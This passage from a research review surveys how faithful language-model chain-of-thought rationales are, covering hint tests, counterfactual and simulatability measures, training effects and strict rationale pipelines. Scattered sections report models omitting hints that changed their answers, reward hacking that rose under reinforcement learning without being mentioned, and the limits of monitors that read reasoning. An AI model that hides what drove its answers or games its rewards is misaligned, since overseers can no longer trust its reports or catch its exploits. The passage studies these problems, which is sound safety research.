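In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues extended the test to nine kinds of hint or other bias. GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong option 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it, and 52 points more often when black squares marked the correct options in the worked examples and the wrong option in the new question. They then read 1,040 responses that followed a hint, from GPT-3.5 and two fine-tuned versions of it. For most kinds of hint, they found no response that acknowledged it. GPT-3.5 acknowledged the user's suggestion in 4% of cases. Reasoning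 models disclose more. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 described such influences 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. They got the usual result with three small models, which did not disclose the hint in at least 80% of the answers that switched. But they argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. To test this, they sampled 128 rationales per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k rationales would disclose the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, the probability was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B and below 0.5 for two Llama models. With hints in metadata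 or marked by black squares, the probability hardly rose as k increased.

This measure can be high even when few rationales disclose the hint. If 10 of 100 rationales disclose it, a random 16 will include at least one of them about 84% of the time, but someone who sees a single rationale still has a 90% chance of learning nothing about the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance disclosure would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint, but if rationales almost never disclose a particular kind, the measure will stay near zero even over 16 samples.

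They also found that rationales written under a hint made the hinted answer more likely even when the question no longer contained the hint, much as in Macar and colleagues' experiments. An undisclosed hint can therefore still influence the answer through the rationale. The disclosure rates are approximate, because the model that checked for disclosure had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%.

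A more practical problem is that the hint test can only check rationales for answers that a hint changed, so it doesn't work on models that ignore hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore them reliably and that Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Mentioning everything

The inserted-word test considers only the insertions that change an answer, so a model could score perfectly by copying the whole question into every rationale. Readers would then learn nothing about which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and argued that a faithful rationale should mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. They also objected to counting only changes in the top answer, because an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may then count as influential while one that moves it from 1%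 to 49% may not.

Their *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT) includes every insertion and measures its influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

influence = ½ · Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

CCT is the correlation between this influence and whether the rationale mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). It ranges from −1 to 1, and a model that mentions words regardless of their influence should score about 0.

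*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a follow-up study by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B. In one, a teacher is warning her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants them to enjoy the trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" moved 97.2 percentage points of probability from "neutral" to "contradiction", an influence of ½ × (0.972 + 0.972), or 0.97. The rationale included the word. In the other, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Making the building "greyish" raised the probability of "entailment" from 0.2% to 93.8%. The rationale was only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A reader would be unlikely to guess that "greyish" mattered without seeing the effect of the edit.

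The table compares the two scoring methods for Llama-2 models that answered first. Each cell gives the percentage of answer-changing insertions that the rationale omitted, followed by CCT.

| Model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.5% / 0.245 | 30.4% / 0.047 | 81.3% / 0.040 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.4% / 0.227 | 28.6% / 0.055 | 82.0% / 0.036 |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.3% / 0.411 | 24.1% / 0.083 | 70.0% / 0.172 |

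The ECQA rationales repeat so much of the question that they mention most inserted words, whether or not those words mattered. Their correlations are therefore close to zero, even though, judged by omissions, they look the most faithful for the two larger models and slightly more faithful than e-SNLI's for the smallest. The largest model had the highest CCT on all three datasets. Writing the rationale before the answer lowered its CCT on e-SNLI to 0.304 and raised it on ComVE to 0.238, so neither order was generally more faithful.

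CCT requires answer probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide. The 2025 study therefore introduced *Phi-CCT*, which records only whether the answer changed. Suppose an experimenter inserts 100 words, with these results:

| | Rationale mentions the word | Rationale omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 30 | 20 |
| Word did not change the answer | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between two yes/no variables is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

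Phi-CCT = (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

The original test would use only the top row and give a score of 60%, the share of influential words that the rationale mentioned. If the model had mentioned all 100 words, that score would rise to 100%, but the correlation would have no variation in mentions to measure. Across the study's models, datasets and prompts, Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, while the original test accounted for 9%.

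Correlation has its own weakness, because it depends on how rare influential words are. The model in the example mentions 60% of influential words and 20% of the others. If those rates held but only 1.4% of insertions changed its answer, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE, Phi-CCT would fall from 0.41 to about 0.12, because nearly all of the words it mentioned would be uninfluential. Correlation therefore favours brief rationales when influential words are rare, and Qwen2.5-72B scored better when the prompt asked for concise rationales than when it asked for comprehensive ones.

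To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues proposed F-AUROC. They ask for rationales of several lengths. For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, which ranges from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect discrimination. A model with only the 60% and 20% rates above would score 0.70 no matter how rare the influential words were.

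The study covered 75 models from 13 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Faithfulness rose with accuracy on every measure, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. But all these scores depend on matching words, so they would not penalise an illogical rationale that included the right ones, and they can miss synonyms. Siegel and colleagues also say that on common-sense tasks like these, an accurate model's real reasons are probably the ones people find plausible. They caution that the trend may therefore not hold where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

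### Predicting the answer to a related question

An observer can also use the rationale for one question to predict the model's answer to another. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, the observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this *counterfactual simulatability*. Testing rationales this way avoids much of the label leakage that affects LAS.

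Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each rationale. Simulators judged whether the rationale implied an answer to each question, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it didn't. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the explained model gave the implied answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so a rationale scores higher if it applies to more varied cases.

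GPT-4 once answered that it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly would not be hard to find. Precision measures how often people's predictions from a rationale match the model's answers to related questions. On StrategyQA, it was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing on these yes/no questions. Writing the rationale before the answer made no clear difference, and precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the rationale.

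Precision can detect at least some invented reasons. When Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. However, unlike LAS, precision does not subtract the simulator's accuracy without the rationale.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their simulators see a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predict the model's answer to the related question with and without the rationale. The score is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

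gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If rationales raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so they eliminated 30% of its errors. Dividing by the original error rate makes scores easier to compare when the starting accuracies differ.

The related questions are real cases that resemble the original. Six of the seven datasets are tables of records, such as patients with possible heart disease or employees who may leave a company. The researchers turned the records into short descriptions and paired each with another that differed in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains questions about whom a self-driving car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset. Five language models acted as simulators for 18 explained models, including versions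 of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

On average, rationales improved predictions for all 18 models. The normalised gain ranged from 11% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37% for Gemma-3-4B. For Qwen3-32B, simulators improved from 71.2% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 36%. The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but size made no clear difference among the commercial ones. The average gain also varied widely by task, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on Moral Machines, where Gemma-3-12B's rationales made predictions worse (−30%).

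Any sensible argument for the original answer might help a simulator, even if it doesn't reflect the explained model's reasons. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each rationale with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They averaged the gains over the three best models in each family.

| Family of the explained model | Gain from its own rationales | Gain from another family's rationales | Difference (points) |
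|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own rationales were significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the substitutes in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it did not require a rationale from the model being explained. Models that give the same answer may have the same reasons for it, in which case a substitute could be accurate too. A substitute could also help by correcting a bias in the simulators. Without a rationale, they wrongly predicted that the answer would change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, and rationales reduced this to 12% to 20%. The small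 difference between a model's own rationales and the substitutes is therefore better evidence of explanatory faithfulness than the overall gain.

The paper classifies between 5% and 15% of rationales as highly misleading, meaning that all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one Moral Machines case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. An observer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong answer.

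Some cases in this count may reflect less badly on the rationales, because all five simulators might also have been wrong without them. A model that answers inconsistently is also hard to predict, however well it explains itself. Repeated sampling suggested that even perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would produce a gain of only 78%, though this is still far above the 36% its rationales achieved.

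### Which edits make a fair test?

With random insertions, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and doesn't have to decide beforehand what ought to matter, but the resulting questions are often strange. For their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that a model judged most natural, and most of those had little effect. When an odd adverb does change an answer, a rationale that doesn't mention it leaves out a real influence, but the omission may reveal little about the model's reasons in ordinary cases.

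An alternative method changes one meaningful concept at a time, such as a patient's age. Matton and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model that identifies the concepts in a question and proposes new values for them. Mayne and colleagues object that concepts are often linked, so changing only one can create impossible cases. When they applied the method to their own data, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They also argue that changing a single concept cannot show whether a rationale captures how several factors interact.

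Real neighbouring cases avoid these problems, but the dataset has to contain suitable ones. For questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues had to generate the edits with a language model. The gain was only 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. The topic and the kind of edit changed together, so either could explain the drop. The gain also shrank as they allowed more features to differ. If the related question is too different, the simulator has to predict what information the model has learned as well as how it reasons.

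As with LAS, the result depends on the choice of simulator. The two strongest simulators improved by only about 5 points when given the rationales, while the other three improved by 11 or 12.

These choices can reverse a conclusion. Larger models appear more faithful in tests that use random words, but in tests that use real neighbouring cases, the improvement levels off after the smallest models. Mayne and colleagues report that Matton and colleagues found faithfulness declining with size. Each result may be right for the behaviour being tested. A rationale can omit a strange word that changed the answer and still help a reader predict ordinary cases. It can also disclose a hint but be useless for predicting anything else.

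Real neighbours are least informative when someone needs to know which factor changed the prediction. In one income-prediction case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a rationale that mentioned neither race nor marital status, but it made a different prediction for a related case that differed in those attributes. The comparison reveals an omission but doesn't show whether race, marital status or the combination was responsible. To find out, a researcher would have to change one attribute at a time.

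## Does training on rationales by itself make them faithful?

The usual training methods don't reward faithfulness, but it could arise as a by-product. A model that learns to write good reasons might come to base its answers on them, and a reward for correct answers might favour models that follow their own written reasoning. The evidence differs between imitation, distillation and reinforcement learning.

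### Imitating human rationales

Some words in e-SNLI, such as "sleeping", predict the label by themselves. If learning to imitate human rationales led a model to use the reasons in them, the model should rely less on those words than the same model trained only on labels.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using answer-first models with 140 to 774 million parameters, built from T5, BART and GPT-2. They looked for words statistically associated with one label in the training data, then picked "hard" test items in which such words appear with a different label, so a model relying on them would answer wrongly.

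The effect of adding rationales depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 examples, rationales raised accuracy on the hard items by 3.6 points for GPT-2 Medium and 1.4 points for BART-Base. With 50,000 examples, they lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. Larger models in the same family generally benefited more, and BART-Large showed no such decline. Results on CommonsenseQA were more mixed.

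The content of the rationales did affect what the models learned. With 1,000 e-SNLI examples, real rationales raised BART-Large's accuracy on hard items by 2.0 points, while rationales shuffled among the items lowered it by 2.5 points. Both estimates were imprecise. On CommonsenseQA, explanations of why the correct answer was right raised test accuracy by 2.2 points, but explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points.

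Ross and colleagues did not examine the rationales their models wrote, so their results are indirect evidence about faithfulness. But if a model relies more on giveaway words after training and still writes rationales like those of the annotators, who had no reason to mention these words, its rationales now reflect less of the actual basis for its answers.

### Learning from flawed rationales

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned the reasoning in its training rationales. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter model write rationales for training problems and sorted the rationales by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models on rationales with right answers, rationales with wrong answers, or human-written solutions. The table gives each model's highest accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition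 problems.

| Model and test | Human solutions | Rationales with right answers | Rationales with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |

These are the best test scores from each training run, so small differences, such as 17% against 19%, may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger gaps on GSM8K.

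Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. First, text from a language model is closer to what the smaller model would write, so it is easier to learn from. In support of this, having the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%. Second, a rationale with a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps. They read ten such rationales from the large model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten that ended in right answers, they found four fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the task was to count the ways to choose four courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model counted the same three combinations three times, missed the other six and arrived at the correct total of nine.

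The content of the rationales still mattered. When Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on rationales that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, its best MATH score was 8%, below the 12% it scored without fine-tuning. When a quarter of the rationales were flawed in this way, it reached 18%.

These experiments show which texts are useful for training, but not whether the trained model uses its own rationale when it answers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step of a rationale. For one model, they paired each problem and its correct answer with a rationale from an unrelated problem. The model never wrote a valid rationale, yet it correctly answered 82% of new problems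 that were no longer than the training problems.

A rationale taken at random from another problem contains no information about the answer to this one, so the model almost certainly worked out its answers along the direct path. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with 15. On problems longer than any in training, it scored about 17%, close to the 15% it could have got by always answering zero. A model trained on correct rationales scored 98.8% at 15 operations and 58.0% at 23. Training on valid reasoning therefore made a large difference, but only on problems too long to solve without it.

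Even the model trained only on valid rationales sometimes wrote invalid ones. On the longest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid rationale, and more than half of those rationales had no errors of arithmetic or form. Puduppully and colleagues point out that they measured validity, not faithfulness. Their checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity has the right value, but the model may really have used that quantity, so the rejected rationale could still be faithful.

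### Distilled models

A distilled model learns from rationales that another model wrote while working towards an answer, whereas the annotators explained answers they already had. This might teach the distilled model to depend on its own text. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with three ordinary instruction-tuned models and two full reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. They used five multiple-choice datasets, and earlier work had found that rationales add little accuracy on most of them. Each model answered once before writing a rationale and again afterwards.

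On average, the distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the full reasoning models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the rationale. This probability rose clearly in the distilled models, often with a jump at the last step, but usually stayed flat in the instruction-tuned models, except on difficult science questions. Results varied among the full reasoning models, with the probability staying mostly flat in Qwen3-32B but less so in QwQ-32B.

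The 65% figure partly reflects poor initial answers. Distilled models were much less certain before they wrote anything, and the instruction-tuned models often matched their final accuracy. A model fine-tuned to write at length before answering may be bad at answering immediately. The result is good evidence that these models needed their rationales, but it doesn't show whether the rationales were accurate. A low rate of change doesn't make a rationale post-hoc either, since a model may consider alternatives and return to its first answer. When the full reasoning models did change an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned ones to end up with the correct one.

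Lewis-Lim and colleagues then ran the hint test on the same models, placing a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted option rose as the rationale went on, although the text never acknowledged the hint. The researchers had expected a model that didn't mention the hint to favour the hinted option from the start and write a rationale that changed nothing. These rationales had causal faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness. In some cases, the full reasoning models showed the reverse. The hinted option was already highly probable before the rationale began and stayed so, even when the rationale attributed the answer to the hint.

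The researchers suggest that distilled models picked up general procedures from R1's outputs. They add that these models had no further training on human preferences, which can reward rationales for pleasing people. They did not test either idea.

Jia and colleagues compared how often two models disclose that a hint influenced them. They added hints to questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. According to four language models acting as judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B acknowledged the hint's influence in 54.3% of these cases and Qwen3-8B in 89.4%.

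Together, the two studies do not show that distillation makes models depend on their rationales while concealing what influenced them. No model appears in both studies. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how often a rationale changed the answer to an ordinary question, while Jia and colleagues measured what models disclosed in their rationales after a hint had changed the answer. A model that seldom follows hints contributes few cases to Jia and colleagues' percentages, and those cases may be unusual. Their two models also differ in family and size, so the 35-point gap may not be due to distillation.

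A fairer design would compare a model with its own distilled version. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and the R1 models built on them. Even then, the paper notes, a difference could come from reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or distillation, because the R1 pipeline combines all three.

Jia and colleagues tested whether measures of dependence on the rationale would rank their two models in the same order as disclosure did. A measure based on gradients did. But when they blocked the answer's access to the rationale, the answer probabilities changed less for Qwen3-8B, the model that disclosed more. Jia and colleagues treat this as a defect of the second measure. That assumes a model that discloses more also depends more on its rationale, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt. The distilled model may have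 relied more on its rationale while disclosing less in it. Because the two measures disagree, the experiment can't show whether it did.

### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Reinforcement learning on correct answers doesn't require a model to imitate anyone's reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on disclosure in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they found that faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off well short of full disclosure. They also studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. Training made models exploit such flaws more often but didn't make them more likely to mention it, so the number of hidden exploits grew.

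Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to count objects and judge spatial relations. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the right format alone. Another model judged whether the conclusion of each rationale matched the answer that followed. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses whose rationale was both correct and consistent with the answer generally fell.

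Zhao and colleagues call this property faithfulness, but state that they mean only agreement between the rationale's conclusion and the answer. Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. Disagreement is stronger evidence against it, because if a rationale concludes that an object faces left and the model answers "right", the model did not take its answer from that conclusion.

Their tests of existing models suggest why this could happen without lowering accuracy. They compared five open models, all trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, with and without their reasoning. On CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. These models could mostly answer from the image and question, so a rationale that contradicted the answer seldom lost them any reward. Commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent, so the decline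 is not inevitable.

In Han and colleagues' test with planted arguments, MiMo-7B's score dropped when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model made almost no difference, with 59.3% of items passed before it and 58.7% after. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions were scored on different sets of questions. The test requires the planted argument to oppose the model's own view, which it did on 54% of items for the version with reinforcement learning alone and 72% for the version with both.

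A model's answers can also improve without its reasoning improving. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes, using rationales that recorded the steps of a search algorithm. Further training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of correct paths but did not consistently make the written steps more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. *FaithRL* (2026) likewise found that GRPO did not meaningfully improve how well the steps of a rationale agreed with reference solutions.

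Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, report a more favourable result. They trained two small reasoning models with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only accuracy and format, and measured how well a second model, the monitor, could detect a hint's influence by reading the rationale. Their score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity

If the monitor detects 80% of the real influences and correctly clears 75% of the other cases, the score is 0.60.

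Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks raised the score by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by a further 0.09 later. With mathematics alone, the score rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. These figures probably overstate the early gains, because the researchers took the highest score from the first 300 steps and measured later changes from that peak. Random variation between checkpoints would raise the early figure and lower the later one.

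The gains in monitorability depended heavily on the training data. Training on science problems alone made Qwen3-4B less monitorable on code. Instruction-following tasks, which require a model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most, even when added after other training. Ability and monitorability did not reliably improve together.

The cause of the gains is less encouraging, because monitorability tended to rise as outputs became less random and as the rationale and answer attended more to the question, but to fall as the answer attended more to the rationale. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", since a model may repeat what is in the question, including a hint, while its answer depends little on its reasoning. To test this dependence, they changed the rationale's conclusion and recorded whether the answer followed. This score and monitorability rose and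 fell together on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less regularly for the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhao and colleagues checked whether a rationale's conclusion matched the answer, while Xiong and colleagues, like Chen, Benton and colleagues, checked whether the rationale revealed a hint. Training could improve one and harm the other. For example, a model might mention the professor's opinion more often and still reason to B before answering C.

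The results may also differ partly because the studies measured at different points in training. Xiong and colleagues saw most of the gain early, which fits the levelling-off that Chen, Benton and colleagues reported. Zhao and colleagues saw consistency decline gradually as training continued, and Han and colleagues tested only finished models. An early rise followed by a plateau or decline would fit all of these results, but nobody has tracked all the measures through a single training run.

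The starting models also differed, since Xiong and colleagues began with models that already wrote long rationales, while Zhao and colleagues began with an ordinary instruction-tuned one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on explicit reasoning, rather than final answers alone, raised its reasoning faithfulness score before any reinforcement learning and helped it learn more once that training began.

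Whether the model needs a rationale to reach the answer probably matters too. If it has to work out the answer in the text, a bad step should lower its reward, but if it can answer without doing so, what it writes makes no difference to the reward. Xiong and colleagues found that the smaller model's average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after hard ones, although this reasoning implies that harder problems should produce more faithful rationales. They suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for the reward to have much effect. If so, the most useful training problems would be ones that a model can solve fairly often, but only by writing out its reasoning.

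In all these experiments the reward depended on the answer and its format, so any change in faithfulness was a side effect. Adding a reward for the form of the reasoning may not help. Han and colleagues applied one such reward, from an open reproduction of R1, to the outputs of four distilled models. It gave an average of 0.67 to outputs whose reasoning did not fit the answer and 0.63 to outputs whose reasoning did. The side effects can also be erratic. Zhao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed sometimes made more difference than changing the training data.

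## Do pipelines that force the answer through the rationale keep the accuracy gains?

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model uses its rationale, so some researchers have built systems that force it to. In a strict pipeline, the second model sees only the rationale, so it can't answer directly from the input. Any accuracy lost this way has to be compared with the *accuracy gain* from rationales, which is the accuracy of a system trained with them minus that of the same base model trained on answers alone.

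STaR's gain on CommonsenseQA was 12.5 points, but many systems had no gain to keep. Hase and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy for any of their four designs. Wiegreffe and colleagues found losses when they trained T5-Base in three ways:

| Dataset | Answers alone (I→O) | Answer, then rationale (I→OR) | Rationale-only pipeline (I→R; R→O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |
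| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |

Accuracy falls throughout this table, by up to 6.14 points for the answer-first model and 16.30 for the pipeline, even though the pipeline has twice as many parameters. For systems like these, the practical question is how much accuracy they lose in exchange for the guarantee.

### Selecting part of the input

The early strict pipelines used *extractive* rationales, which are copied from the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. The generator selects some of the words in a review, and the encoder predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. For a beer rated five stars for its looks, the generator selected "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

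Nobody told the generator which words to choose. Both networks learned by minimising a single cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (times the selection starts or stops)

The last two terms keep the selection short and continuous. Suppose the true rating is 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction is 0.9, λ₁ is 0.0003 and λ₂ is 0.0006. If the generator selects ten words in a row, the loss is 0.01 + 0.003 + 0.0012, or about 0.014. If it selects ten isolated words that lead to the same prediction, the selection has ten starts and ten stops, and the loss is 0.025.

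The encoder's error on the selected words was close to that of the best encoder given the full review. In a second task, finding similar questions on a technical support forum, selecting words helped slightly. A system that used 11.6% of the words scored 54.6 on a 100-point ranking measure, compared with 53.0 for one that read the full body of each question, which often contained irrelevant detail. Using only the question titles worked better than either, scoring 60.0.

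Lei and colleagues also checked the selected words against sentences that people had marked as describing each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 80% for mouthfeel. These figures measure plausibility. The design is strict only because the encoder never sees the unselected words.

Selecting words is an all-or-nothing choice, so the two networks have to learn by trial and error, which makes training unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided this with a method called FRESH, which trains its parts separately:

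1. Train a model on the full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score the importance of each word.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the extracted words.

The importance scores don't have to describe the first model accurately, because the guarantee applies only to the final classifier. The table gives macro F1 scores for the best variant of each method on five datasets. Macro F1 is averaged over the classes and has a maximum of 1.

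| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of single sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AgNews (topics of news items) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies (sentiment of film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

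FRESH lost only 0.01 on the film reviews and MultiRC. Its largest loss was on SST, where the average text has 17 words and the classifier receives three or four of them. The loss can disappear with a different way of scoring importance. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports 97.1 for FRESH on Yelp reviews and 96.9 for a model given the full text.

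These tasks suit the design because part of the text is often enough to give the answer. Jain and colleagues found that people who classified film reviews from extracts alone were right 92% of the time with continuous passages from FRESH and 84% of the time with passages chosen at random. A long review repeats its verdict, so many different extracts would support the same answer. This makes the guarantee easy to provide, but an extract can be sufficient without containing whatever led the system to select it.

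### When the rationale has to add something

The hamburger question does not include the fact that meals with friends are usually enjoyable. A rationale for a question like this has to supply knowledge that the input lacks, so the explaining model has to write new text. To find out why their strict pipeline did so badly in these cases, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained an answering model on human rationales, without the questions, and then gave it rationales from different sources. For comparison, they trained another model that also received the question.

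| What the answering model reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and human rationale | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Human rationale alone | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Model's rationale alone, written after an answer | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Model's rationale alone, written before any answer | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

The difference of 1 to 12 points between the top two rows measures how much the human rationales leave out. For the hamburger question, the answering model receives "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", but not the question. The loss is small on e-SNLI, probably because the annotators were told to write rationales that made sense on their own. Even there, a rationale such as "A woman is not a person" could go with either a contradiction or an entailment, depending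 on the sentences.

Replacing human rationales with ones written before any answer lowers accuracy much more, by 31 points on CoS-E v1.0. The explaining model writes better than this drop suggests, because the annotators knew the correct answer, whereas the model has to work it out, and a model trained on answers alone gets only 69% of these questions right. The answering model was also trained on human rationales and was given generated ones only at test time, which may account for some of the drop.

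The lower two rows give a fairer comparison, because both use generated text. On CoS-E v1.0, the answer-first model was right 64.84% of the time. When the answering model read only the rationales for those answers, it was right 62.00% of the time. Passing the answer through the text therefore lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, and writing the rationale before any answer lowered it by a further 8.5. The losses on CoS-E v1.11 were similar, at 2.5 and 7.7 points. So free text can convey an answer well enough, but the explaining model was poor at finding one. It learned to imitate rationales and never received the correct answers as a training signal.

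As with LAS, post-hoc rationales did better than those written before an answer was chosen. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that strict pipelines are unsuitable for reasoning tasks like these and turned to self-rationalising models.

### One rationale for every answer

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) tried to stop the explaining model from determining the answer in advance. They trained three copies of GPT-2 on e-SNLI, one for each label, so that every sentence pair gets a rationale for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral. A separate model, RoBERTa, then chooses the label. In a strict version, NILE-PH, it receives only the three rationales, and in the main version it also receives the sentence pair. The table gives accuracy on SNLI, which supplied the training data, and on MNLI, which contains sentences from other kinds of text.

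| System | What the answering model reads | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
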